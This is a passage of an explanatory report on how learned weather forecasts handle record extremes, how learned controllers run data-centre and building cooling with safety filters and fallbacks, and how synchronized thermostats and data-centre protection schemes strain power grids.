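The result also depends on which dataset defines the records. Wessel and colleagues mainly checked the forecasts against ECMWF's operational analysis, which contained 795,818 record-breaking cases in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the learned models' advantage mostly disappeared, and which system performed better varied with the measure and the time of day. The team therefore compared the forecasts with observations from 5,778 weather stations, where the learned models again did better, by 7–19%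 on the Brier score. About half of the station records were still hotter than every run of the learned ensembles, compared with just over 60% for ECMWF's ensemble. Some of these misses are probably local peaks that a forecast for a whole grid cell can't show.

The baseline is also a problem, because WeatherNext 2's training data may already include values above some of the maximums used to define records. Wessel and colleagues define a record as anything above the maximum for 1979 to 2017, but Van Velthoven and colleagues report that the version used for the 2022 forecasts was trained on data through 2021.

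*Beyond the record* uses records up to 2021 to test four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind. Its score covers both the probability and the severity of a record. Two days ahead, all four beat ECMWF's ensemble, by 18–34% on heat records and 34–41% on cold records. Ten days ahead, the advantages shrink to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. The wind results are more mixed. Three of the four beat ECMWF's ensemble at the record boundary, but two of those lose their advantage on more extreme winds at longer lead times. The smallest model does worse than ECMWF's ensemble throughout.

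For heat, the learned models' advantage grows to 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond the old record, but only 28 readings in the test were that hot. Most of the gain came from cases in which no such extreme occurred, because ECMWF's ensemble predicted these extremes about eight times as often as they happened. On the 28 readings, WeatherNext 2's forecasts scored 18% worse than ECMWF's. Fewer false alarms are useful, since people stop responding to warnings that keep proving wrong, but they don't show that a model gives better warning of the worst heat. The cold results are stronger evidence of better warning of extremes, because WeatherNext 2's error score was about half of ECMWF's on the 203 most extreme cold readings.

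### Cyclones in the right place but too weak

Evacuation decisions depend on forecasts of a cyclone's position and strength several days ahead. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. They had enough data to compare predicted positions for 41 storms from 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, assigned a higher probability to the storm's actual position than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of these storms. GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, did so for 78%. However, the paper cites another benchmark in which a US physics-based ensemble predicted storm tracks better than the learned ensembles did.

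The learned models' peak winds were too weak, especially in the first days of a forecast, while ECMWF's stayed within 10% of the reference. The spread of the learned models' ensembles also didn't match their errors. Officials who use the storm's forecast category to plan an evacuation could therefore choose the right stretch of coast but clear it too late.

The weak winds may have little to do with extrapolation. ERA5 itself underestimates cyclone winds, and the models may have learned to do the same. Both still produced storms of roughly ERA5's strength after further training on better data. But they largely preserved the relationship between wind and central pressure, which suggests that a correction for intensity could work. Chalumeau and colleagues also tested the models only on storms that had formed, so the test doesn't show how often the models predict cyclones that never develop.

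### New to one place or new everywhere

A global model has a large advantage over one trained on a single city's weather. Suppose a certain kind of storm hits any given place once in 1,000 years. Forty years of local data would contain 0.04 such storms on average. If 50 places around the world have similar conditions and their storms are independent, the global data should contain

$$\frac{40 \times 50}{1{,}000} = 2.$$

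The Dubai forecasts suggest that a model may learn something useful from two examples. But if the conditions exist in only one place, the expected number of examples is still 0.04.

The evidence now supports using learned ensembles to forecast locally unprecedented heat and cold. In most comparisons, they predict the probability of a record at least as well as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, although the 2026 studies cover a single year and the result can change with the reference data. The evidence is weaker for wind. For rain, it consists mostly of case studies, such as those of Dubai and Henan, because the studies that evaluated ensembles on record-breaking events didn't include rain.

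These results don't show that a learned model can forecast an event unlike any in its training data. Counting broken records can't settle the question, because a record in one city may resemble an ordinary day in another, and an unusual combination of conditions may break no record. The experiment that removed strong cyclones from FourCastNet's training data is a more direct test, and the model performed poorly. But FourCastNet was an early model, so the result may not hold for newer ensembles. Wessel and colleagues recommend more experiments of this kind and say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation.

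Grid planners also need to know how often extreme heat will occur, and a model that forecasts next week well may get this wrong. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), including two from the French grid operator RTE, trained a learned model on 100 years of simulated climate. The 50,000 simulations it generated gave the wrong frequency even for heatwaves that should occur about once a decade. However, the model was good at identifying which runs of a physics-based model were heading towards a heatwave. When the researchers used it to choose which of 400 physics-based runs to continue, they obtained accurate frequencies for far rarer events.

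Combining the two kinds of model has also helped with real forecasts. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, a regional physics-based model could usefully forecast 400 mm of rain up to three days ahead when it used a US physics-based model for the surrounding weather. Messori and colleagues report that this limit rose to 8.5 days when Pangu-Weather supplied that input instead. Most learned models need physics-based ones for their training data and the starting conditions of each forecast. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) warns that if physics-based modelling deteriorates, the learned models will lose both.

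An operator that weights forecasts by past performance, as PJM does, could come to rely less on physics-based models without deciding to. Nearly all of the track record comes from ordinary days, when a learned model that gives a single-valued forecast does best, so such a model could have most of the weight when a record storm arrives.

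## Learned control of cooling in data centres and buildings

In some data centres and large buildings, learned software adjusts the cooling equipment itself every few minutes, whereas a forecast only informs someone else's decision. The software's designers have published how it chooses settings and which safeguards are meant to stop bad choices, in far more detail than Waymo has given about how its cars handle floods.

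### Five minutes in a chiller plant

A large building's cooling plant typically moves heat through two loops of water. Cold water in the first loop picks up heat from the building's air. Chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, transfer that heat to the second loop, and cooling towers outside release it by evaporating some of the water. Most plants use conventional automation, which sets how many machines to run and how cold to make the water by fixed rules rather than learned ones.

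*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a learned controller from DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane. Every five minutes, BCOOLER reads 50 measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates, and generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings within fixed limits. Neural networks then predict how much energy the plant would use with each combination over the next 15 minutes, and whether any measurement would leave its permitted range. BCOOLER discards the combinations predicted to push a measurement out of range and usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use from the rest. The building's management system checks that choice, and can change it, before passing it to the equipment.

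In 5% of rounds, BCOOLER instead picks a setting that looks promising but uncertain, to learn from the result. With 288 rounds a day, it runs about 14 of these small experiments daily on an occupied building, using only settings that have passed the filter.

### From advice to direct control

Google first used AI to advise on cooling. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, trained neural networks to predict the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to its computers' energy use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to rule out recommendations that would break operating limits. At a live data centre, the system cut cooling energy by 40% and total overhead, meaning all energy not used by the computers, by 15%. If the computers draw 10 MW and the overhead is 1.2 MW (invented figures), a 15% cut in overhead saves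 0.18 MW, or about 1.6% of the site's electricity.

Staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so Google let the software control the equipment directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. The software achieved this despite being deliberately restricted to a narrow range of settings.

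Both results come from company blog posts. The second result compares the plants with their own past performance, so it may include the effects of other improvements. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that the 40% claim was criticised for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Google did publish a conference paper on a related system. In *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (2018), Lu, Ryu and colleagues report that a learned controller could safely regulate a server floor after a few hours.

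Researchers also disagree about whether Google's system is reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as such without a public primary source establishing that it is. Luo and colleagues call BCOOLER reinforcement learning and say its core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres. Either way, the software learned its predictions from data.

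### Nine and thirteen per cent

BCOOLER's live trials are stronger evidence because they compared two controllers on the same equipment. The trials took place at a university plant that cools several campus buildings and at a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, BCOOLER and Trane's rules alternated daily for three months. The team dropped the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

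BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than Trane's rules at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use site. Trane had tuned its rules while preparing the sites, so the savings over an average plant might be larger. But the figures cover only the chiller plant, not the fans that blow air through the buildings.

Much of the saving came in cool weather and at low demand. One technique was to run the cooling towers harder so that the chillers needed less power, which reduced the plant's total electricity use. When it was hot and demand was high, the machines were already running near full capacity and BCOOLER had fewer options. Both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons. Luo and colleagues think the varied weather suggests that BCOOLER would work all year, but a trial through a full summer might have found a smaller saving. The survey describes the evidence as two live experiments,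 not a broad, durable rollout.

### Networks that ignored the controls

The hardest problem was that the old rules rarely varied their settings. Networks trained on such data could predict energy use well from weather and demand alone, so they often ignored the settings, which made them useless for control. In effect, BCOOLER would have caused its own distribution shift as soon as it chose a setting the rules had never used.

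The prediction error was low despite this fault. The engineers found it by changing one setting at a time, such as the number of chillers, and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as expected from physics and past data. They then restricted which measurements each network could use and trained the networks only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although operation under the rules had produced about ten times as much.

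The limits also caused problems. The team eventually wrote down 59 limits on settings and 24 on measurements. Facility managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable one in advance. Some limits conflicted and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others prevented actions that were routine under the old rules, and the team worked with Trane to relax them.

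Sensors also drifted. One chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, and BCOOLER learned to compensate by setting the chiller to 47°F to get 45°F water. This saved energy, but if a technician recalibrated the thermometer, the learned correction would be wrong until BCOOLER adapted. BCOOLER retrained every day, which should shorten that period.

### Discarding uncertain settings

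BCOOLER uses disagreement between networks as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. It has ten networks with the same design but different random starting points. For each setting, it takes the average prediction $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the ten, and keeps the setting only if

$$\mu + \sigma \le u,$$

where $u$ is the limit. Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F (7.2°C). If the networks predict 44.2°F on average with a standard deviation of 0.3, the setting passes at 44.5°F. If they predict 43.8°F with a standard deviation of 1.5, it fails at 45.3°F, although its average is cooler.

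Google's data centres add a second check that doesn't depend on the networks. Gamble and Gao explain that the cloud software tests its choice against the operators' limits, and the local control system then tests it against its own limits. If the software breaks a limit, control passes smoothly to conventional rules, and operators can switch the software off at any time. BCOOLER likewise hands control back if it has no permitted action or breaks a limit by more than a set tolerance. In some of these cases, Trane had to flip a switch before BCOOLER could resume.

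This is a much better fallback than the remote assistants Waymo relied on in the San Francisco blackout, because a cooling plant has a complete conventional controller on site that can take over within minutes. Handing over in a heatwave should also give up little of the energy saving, because BCOOLER saves least then.

The evidence for these measures as a whole is encouraging. In one trial, BCOOLER kept measurements within their limits about as often as the rule-based controls did. Both sometimes broke limits that the team had set too tight. Luo and colleagues say the trials were too short, and outside conditions too variable, to tell how much each measure contributed. They don't report how often BCOOLER handed back control.

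The trials also do not show what would happen in weather far outside the record. Ten networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way. If none of them has learned that the number of chillers matters, their predictions will match and the filter will not detect the error. The local check would still catch any setting that someone had thought to forbid, but no others. The old rules may not suit record heat either, because engineers wrote them from past experience.

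### Trials beyond Google

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of learned control in a commercial data centre in China during 2024. The software learned entirely from existing records, without first trying out settings on the equipment. It controlled the fans and cold-water valves of the units that cool the server rooms. The operator initially let it run only 4 of the 11 units in a room, and later all 11.

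The team saw no breach of the temperature limits in more than 2,000 hours. The cooling units used 14–21% less energy, relative to the servers' energy use, than under simple feedback controllers. The trial was independent of Google but not of the industry, because several of the researchers work for a data-centre company.

The percentage also applies to a small amount of power. In one room, the cooling units' average draw fell from about 24 kW to 20 kW, while the servers drew about 550 kW. The software mostly slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly wider, which can make chillers elsewhere on the site work harder. The software's reward penalises open valves, and Zhan and colleagues expect the extra energy to be marginal, but their headline figure excludes the chillers' electricity.

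Their most useful safety result came from a small test rig, with 22 servers and one cooling unit, that researchers had built to find failures in learned cooling control. Two other learned methods failed there because they saved energy by letting the air get too warm. Before anyone tried one of these methods, CCA, on real equipment, *Transforming Cooling Optimization for Green Data Center via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) had reported that it cut cooling costs by about 11% in simulation and cooling energy by about 15% on recorded data from a Singapore supercomputing centre.

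Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot, begun in 2021, in which a learned model sets the airflow in one data-centre region. Meta trains the model on past readings and on simulated conditions that the region hasn't yet experienced. Fan energy fell by 20% on average, and temperatures stayed within specification. This training can prepare the model for a heatwave before one happens, provided that the simulator is accurate under those conditions.

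A simulator's accuracy is easier to check in ordinary weather than in unusual weather. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2024), from Google Research and several universities, provides data from 11 North American buildings and a simulator for training controllers. In a demonstration, the researchers tuned the simulator to a Californian office using two days of data from July 2023. On the third day, its temperatures were off by an average of 0.56°C. This result is little evidence of how accurate the simulator would be during a cold snap in January. The project's webpage covers initial live trials, but the paper reports no results from running a trained controller in these buildings.

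The newest work concerns whether a controller can work in a building it was not trained on. Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues (2026) write in *The Smart Buildings Challenge* that most controllers work well only in the building they were made for. Their contest, which closes in January 2027, scores each entry on six unseen simulated buildings in five unseen climates. The same generator produced the training and test buildings, so the contest tests new examples of familiar types. The organisers plan live trials at four real sites afterwards. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms.

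### Putting a price on water

BCOOLER's reward is the negative of the plant's energy use, with no term for water. Luo and colleagues don't report water use. Running the towers harder may have changed it only slightly, because evaporation depends mainly on how much heat the towers release. The trade-off between energy and water is sharper in a plant that can choose between evaporative and dry cooling.

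Suppose a data centre can release a share $w$ of its heat by evaporation and the rest through dry coolers. All the numbers here are invented. The cooling system draws $500 - 300w + 100w^2$ kilowatts, so evaporation saves electricity, but each further step saves less than the last. It also consumes $5w$ cubic metres of water an hour. If electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour and water costs $p$ dollars per cubic metre, the hourly cost is

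$$C(w) = 0.10\,(500 - 300w + 100w^2) + 5pw.$$

The cheapest share is $w = 1.5 - 0.25p$, or the nearest possible value if that falls outside the range from 0 to 1. The table shows the hourly cost of three settings.

| Share evaporative | Electricity | Water per hour | Water free | Water at $2 | Water at $4 | Water at $6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 kW | 5 m³ | **$30.00** | **$40.00** | $50.00 | $60.00 |
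| 50% | 375 kW | 2.5 m³ | $37.50 | $42.50 | **$47.50** | $52.50 |
| 0% | 500 kW | 0 m³ | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 | **$50.00** |

If the objective includes only electricity, the software always chooses full evaporation. Adding a $2 water tariff raises the bill but, like the office tower's $2 penalty, doesn't change the setting. At $4, the software halves its water use, and at $6 it stops using water.

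A limit on water use can have the same effect as a price. If the utility capped the site's use at 2.5 cubic metres an hour, the software would choose 50% at any price up to $4. Setting a cap doesn't require agreement on what water is worth, but someone has to change it when the reservoir refills.

In other plants, saving energy also saves water. Meta's data centres draw in outside air, which they cool by evaporation on hot days and humidify on dry ones. Moving less air means cooling and humidifying less of it, and water use in the pilot fell by 4%. Meta says its reward concerns energy or water efficiency but doesn't say how it weights the two.

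### Carbon and indoor air

Using less water in the example means using more electricity, which causes emissions at power stations. If carbon dioxide costs $100 a tonne and the grid emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, these emissions add $0.04 to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. With water at $4, the best evaporative share then rises from 50% to 79%. On a windy night, when the grid emits only 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, the best share is 55%. A controller that accounts for both costs therefore needs a feed of the grid's current emissions as well as a water price, and its best setting will change from hour to hour even in constant weather.

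Some researchers already include carbon in the objective. *Low Emission Building Control with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a controller that aims to minimise emissions while keeping rooms comfortable, and reports that in its best case emissions were 31.46% lower than with a rule-based controller. The 2026 contest gives comfort a weight of 0.6 and energy cost and carbon 0.2 each. But in the control suite's simulator, too much weight on cost or carbon could lead the software to lower the temperature of the heating water. The building then needed more airflow to stay warm, and the fans later used much more electricity.

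Indoor air quality is easier to overlook, because a room can be at a perfect temperature and still be stuffy. Outside air costs energy to heat or cool, so a controller that counts only energy and temperature gains by bringing in less of it. The control suite's reward leaves air quality out, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest adding a penalty or a hard minimum based on the American ventilation standard, which for an office is

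$$V_{\min} = 5P + 0.06A,$$

where $V_{\min}$ is the flow of outside air in cubic feet per minute, $P$ is the number of people and $A$ is the floor area in square feet. An office of 10,000 square feet with 50 people needs 850 cubic feet per minute (about 400 litres a second). If the rate per person rises from 5 to 30, a figure they give for managing infection risk, the total becomes 2,100.

The contest uses simpler, fixed limits. Its simulator never recirculates more than 70% of the air and keeps every room's damper at least 10% open, so an entry can't save energy by shutting off the air. But a damper that is 10% open may let in enough air for two people and far too little for a full meeting room. More outside air can also be harmful, since a controller that follows the formula would draw in wildfire smoke unless it also measured particles outdoors.

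Even the comfort term depends on knowing who is in the building. The control suite had no occupancy data for its initial dataset, so it assumes that workers arrive and leave at random within set hours and that nobody is there at weekends. The term applies no penalty for temperature when a room is assumed to be empty, so it leaves out the discomfort of a cleaner working on a Sunday in July. The researchers would prefer to use motion sensors or badge records, which could fix this.

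## Thermostats and data centres that react at the same moment

BCOOLER and similar systems each control a single site. Thousands of controllers can run their own sites well and still strain the power grid they share if they all act at the same moment. Most of the controllers in this section follow fixed rules rather than learning from data, but learned controllers with common software would have the same weakness. Two copies of a trained network give the same output for the same input, just as two copies of a rule do.

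### Six o'clock on a winter morning

A programmable thermostat saves energy by letting a house cool overnight and heating it again before people get up. Zachary Lee and K. Max Zhang of Cornell University studied the side effects in *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (2022). Utility Dive reports that their data came from Ecobee owners who had opted into the company's data-sharing programme.

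If hundreds of homes set their heating to come on at 6 AM, demand peaks at 6:05. In a New York winter, that is about an hour before daylight, so solar panels are producing nothing. Lee and Zhang estimate that such schedules increase peak demand by nearly 50%, according to Slashdot's *Smart Thermostats Inadvertently Strain Electric Power Grids* (2022). Industrial News quotes them blaming the "unintended system-level consequences of focusing purely on local energy efficient control".

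The 50% figure describes a future risk. Zhang told Utility Dive that the grid didn't have this problem yet because few homes had heat pumps. People who volunteer their thermostat data may keep different hours from their neighbours. The researchers' public code, *smart-heat*, comes with almost no data, so checking the result requires getting the records from Ecobee.

An invented city shows how much the timing matters. It has 100,000 heat pumps, each drawing 3 kW at full power. If they all start at 6 AM, they add

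$$100{,}000 \times 3\text{ kW} = 300\text{ MW}$$

at once. Suppose each one runs at full power for 30 minutes to warm the house and then averages 1 kW to keep it warm. Demand stays at 300 MW until 6:30 and then drops to 100 MW.

Now spread the starts evenly between 5 and 7 AM. About 833 heat pumps start each minute, so demand never climbs faster than 2.5 MW a minute. It peaks at 7 AM, when the last quarter of the homes are still warming up and the rest are holding their temperature:

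$$25{,}000 \times 3\text{ kW} + 75{,}000 \times 1\text{ kW} = 150\text{ MW}.$$

The peak has halved, but a home that starts heating at 5 AM uses about 1 kWh more than if it had started at 6, and a home that starts at 7 is cold at breakfast.

### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

The thermostats react together because they share a clock, and data centres can do so because they share the voltage of the local grid. On 10 July 2024, that shared voltage caused data centres using about 1,500 MW to disconnect from the grid together in northern Virginia, in the zone of the utility Dominion. *Incident Review* describes the event and was published by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's large power grids.

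At about 7 PM, a lightning arrester (a device that protects equipment from surges) failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Circuit breakers disconnected the line and then automatically tried to reconnect it, which often works because many faults are brief. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit. The breakers made three staggered attempts at each end of the line, and the area had six faults in 82 seconds. The protection system cleared each fault correctly, but the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal during the faults.

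| Dip | Seconds after the first | Duration | Dips in the past minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 ms | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 ms | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 ms | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 ms | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 ms | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 ms | 2 |

Data centres protect their computers from such dips with uninterruptible power supplies. In most designs, batteries take over within a fraction of a second and the site returns to the grid once the voltage recovers. Some designs use a flywheel and a diesel engine instead, and staff typically have to switch those sites back to the grid by hand.

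Many sites also had a counter that switched them to backup power after a set number of dips within a set time, typically three in one minute. They then stayed on backup power until somebody manually reconnected them. NERC staff called this "3 strikes you're out" in a presentation (NERC, 2025). At the third dip, about 1,260 MW of load left the grid without being disconnected by utility equipment, and it did not return for hours.

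Power stations were now producing more than customers were using, so the grid's frequency rose from 60 Hz to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, because lightly loaded lines lose less voltage. Operators brought it down by switching off capacitor banks, which support the voltage when demand is heavy. NERC found that neither rise reached a dangerous level, but it was concerned that a larger loss of demand might cause one that did.

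### What each site could measure

The counter is a sensible rule for one site, because three dips in a minute suggest that the supply is failing and batteries last only long enough to start a generator. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that a transfer to battery costs the owner nothing, while a dropped rack of servers "costs everything". He calls each transfer a clean success from inside the building. He attributes the trouble to the industry copying the same designs from campus to campus.

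The sites failed the first step of the four-step test. Their instruments recorded the voltage dips but not how many neighbouring sites were about to disconnect. Just before the third transfer, the voltage at any one site would have been the same whether it was disconnecting alone or with all the others, so no software could have told the difference from that reading. One careful owner couldn't have prevented the loss either, because keeping a 60 MW site connected would have reduced it by less than 5%.

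A controller trained by reinforcement learning on one site's records would have the same gap. Its reward would presumably penalise lost servers, and the records would show no harm to anyone from the site's past transfers, because no other site was transferring at the same time. The designers could correct this by training many copies together in a simulator that includes the grid, but they would first have to know about the problem.

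NERC writes that grid planners had historically prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations, but not for simultaneous losses of demand on this scale. The growth of data centres was a distribution shift for their studies, much as the lockdowns were for demand forecasters.

### From 1,500 to 3,800 megawatts

Dominion's zone lost about another 1,500 MW of load on 17 February 2025. Cryptocurrency mines can behave similarly, and NERC (2026) announced a separate review of how they had dropped load after faults that the grid had cleared normally.

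The largest event so far in PJM's region came on 22 July 2026. PJM reports that at 7:56 AM a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia out of service, and 2,970 MW of data centres switched to backup power. This raised the grid voltage, which led other data centres to disconnect, removing another 1,099 MW of demand. The second group could measure the effect of the first, but responded to it only as another disturbance, and disconnecting increased the surplus of power.

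Dominion puts the total at about 3,800 MW. The two waves add up to slightly more, perhaps because some load returned between them. The findings are preliminary. PJM's demand fell 3.8%, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. Operators turned down power stations and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, within the 30 that the standard allows. PJM reports no significant effect on reliability, so outsiders have so far faced mostly a risk of harm.

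Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said the data centres were "too sensitive" and disconnected too early. Savalia rejects that diagnosis for the 2024 event, which he attributes to two uncoordinated protection schemes. He describes the 2026 loss as the same failure mode, but PJM described a single fault and did not mention counting. Removing the counters might therefore have prevented most of the 2024 event but little of the 2026 loss.

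### Random delays

The simplest remedy for the heat pumps is to have each thermostat choose its own random start time between 5 and 7 AM. Lee and Zhang suggest staggering, along with teaching people to use their thermostats better. In the invented city, a quarter of the homes are warming up at any moment after 5:30. With independent random delays, the standard deviation of that number is

$$\sqrt{100{,}000 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 137\text{ homes},$$

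or about 0.4 MW. Chance alone therefore spreads the load almost as evenly as a planner could, with no communication at all. The delays do have to be independent, which the robotaxis' requests for help were not. They also have to apply after a power cut, or every heat pump will restart when the electricity comes back.

A data centre can't wait a random few minutes before protecting its servers from a dip that lasts 60 milliseconds, but owners could vary the number of dips after which their sites stay off the grid. Suppose the 1,260 MW came from 30 sites of 42 MW each, and that six sites set their counters to three dips, six to four, and so on up to seven. In 2024, 252 MW would have left at the third dip and another 252 MW at the fourth. The other 756 MW would have stayed, because no minute contained more than four dips. Somebody would have to persuade the owners of those 18 sites to accept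 more risk than the other owners.

### Prices that move the peak

A price signal can shift heating to a time when electricity is plentiful. But if every home receives the same price, it prompts them to switch on heating at the same time, just as the air conditioners all started when the cheap tariff began.

Suppose electricity in the invented city costs 18 cents per kWh from 5:30 to 6:00 and 30 cents afterwards. A household that starts heating at 6:00 pays 45 cents for the 1.5 kWh needed to warm the home. One that starts at 5:30 pays 27 cents for the same warming and another 15 cents to stay warm until 6:30, so it saves 3 cents. Few people would change a thermostat for that, but software that minimises the bill will do it every time. The 300 MW peak then moves to 5:30. If the utility raises the 5:30 price for the next day, the peak moves again. The problem gets worse as the software improves,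 because more homes find the cheapest half-hour.

The utility could give different groups of homes different cheap periods, or raise the price as more homes book a slot, so that 5:30 is no longer cheap for the 50,000th home. Either way, the price has to reflect what the other homes are doing.

### Rules for riding through

For data centres, regulators have mostly turned to *ride-through* requirements, which oblige a site to stay connected during a short disturbance or return almost at once. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) proposes letting a site cut its demand as far as it needs to in a deep voltage dip. The site must then be back above 90% of its earlier demand within two seconds after the voltage returns to between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal. Under this rule, the 2024 event would have caused brief losses of demand instead of one that lasted for hours, provided the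 rule held for repeated dips.

Local utilities differ in how many repeated voltage disturbances a site must withstand. Dominion requires sites to withstand at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, which closely matches what happened in 2024. AEP, another utility in PJM's region, requires them to withstand two consecutive voltage excursions, so a site that met only the minimum could still disconnect at the third.

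A simultaneous return within two seconds helps, because the power stations are still producing for the missing load. After an hour, operators have turned those stations down, so a simultaneous return would be a second shock. Sites that have been disconnected that long should come back gradually, and PJM plans to set limits in early 2027 on how fast they may do so.

Owners bear the burden of riding through disturbances. Savalia writes that doing so lets a disturbance reach further into the building, that some equipment would need design changes that take years, and that some installed equipment can't do it. Texas's rule, which took effect on 1 August 2026, exempts many sites that were already operating or had signed connection agreements before mid-November 2025. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) gives sites already built or planned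 until at least November 2027 to comply, but PJM may require compliance sooner from a site that contributes to instability.

National rules will take longer. In May 2026, NERC told grid companies to collect data centres' protection settings and install fault recorders, with no penalty for those that didn't (*Essential Action to Industry*, 2026). On 16 July, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered binding standards by the end of the year (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). Patel reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to the commission in November.

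NERC's first standards cover studies, data, communication and monitoring. PJM says a later phase, probably in 2027, will cover ride-through. Wind and solar plants went through the same process after they too disconnected during minor disturbances. PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019, and FERC (2025) approved a mandatory ride-through standard six years later.

Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the new standards would apply to sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above. The 30 hypothetical sites of 42 MW each would all fall below the 50 MW threshold, although together they could drop 1,260 MW. Meier (2026) describes in *NERC Computational Load Update* a planned follow-up that would require grid planners to study the loss of whole clusters.

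### Coordination from the centre

A grid operator can see the total across all sites, which no single site can see. The draft standards that Meier summarises would require data centres to follow operators' instructions and keep a line of communication open. That should help the sites return to the grid in an orderly way. It can't prevent the loss itself, because the third dip in 2024 came 16 seconds after the first and the sites reacted to it almost instantly.

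Operators therefore have to coordinate in advance, and to do that they need to know the settings. Savalia reports that when the settings are in doubt, ERCOT in Texas tells planners to assume that a site disconnects whenever voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it stays disconnected for the rest of the simulation. This gives owners a reason to document what their equipment can withstand. In return, he asks utilities to publish their reclosing sequences, and NERC advises utilities to consider sensitive loads when they set those sequences. Fewer attempts to reconnect the Virginia line might have kept the count below three, but would sometimes leave a line out of service after a fault had cleared.

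With heat pumps, a utility or manufacturer has enough time to assign each home a start time, and it could put early risers first. But a mistaken command could then start all 100,000 heat pumps at once. If each thermostat adds its own random delay to any command it receives, the heat pumps will start at different times even when the command is a mistake.

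## Navigation apps and adaptive traffic signals

Heat pumps set to run in the cheapest half-hour all run at once, and drivers looking for the fastest road can similarly crowd onto the same one. A simple calculation shows how much each driver delays the others and how a charge could correct this.

### What one more car costs

Suppose 1,000 drivers cross a town every morning. They can use a highway, which always takes 20 minutes, or a residential street, which takes $x/50$ minutes when $x$ cars are on it. With 400 cars, the street takes 8 minutes, so drivers switch from the highway until all 1,000 are on the street and it takes 20 minutes too. Together they spend 20,000 minutes driving, the same as if the street didn't exist.

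For any other split, the total is

$$T(x) = 20\,(1{,}000 - x) + \frac{x^2}{50},$$

which is lowest at $x = 500$. The street then takes 10 minutes and the total is 15,000. But this split won't last, because anyone on the highway can save 10 minutes by moving to the street. Each car that moves slows the 500 already there by a fiftieth of a minute, or 10 minutes in all, and its driver has no reason to care.

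A charge for using the street, worth 10 minutes of a driver's time, would give some drivers a reason to take the highway. The street trip and the charge together would be equivalent to 20 minutes, the same as the highway, so nobody would gain by switching. Economists call this a corrective or Pigouvian charge, after Arthur Pigou, who discussed a two-road example in 1920. The charge doesn't make drivers better off, since each of them still bears the equivalent of 20 minutes. The whole saving of 5,000 minutes becomes revenue, and drivers benefit only if somebody spends it on them.

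Now suppose each car also brings noise, fumes and danger that the street's residents consider as bad as losing 6 minutes. The total for drivers and residents is $T(x) + 6x$, which is lowest at $x = 350$. Driving down the street then takes 7 minutes, so the charge has to rise to 13 minutes, with 7 for the delay to other drivers and 6 for the harm to residents.

| Cars on the street | Drivers' time | Cost to residents | Total |
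|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (everyone chooses freely) | 20,000 | 6,000 | 26,000 |
| 500 (least driving time) | 15,000 | 3,000 | 18,000 |
| 350 (least total cost) | 15,450 | 2,100 | 17,550 |
| 0 (street closed) | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

Software that minimised total travel time would send 500 cars down the street. It would account for the delay each car causes other drivers, which no individual driver does, but not for the effects on residents.

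In this example, closing the street is also better than leaving it open to everyone. The closure adds no time to drivers' trips, because unrestricted use had already made the street as slow as the highway. This assumes that extra traffic doesn't slow the highway, but on real highways it does.

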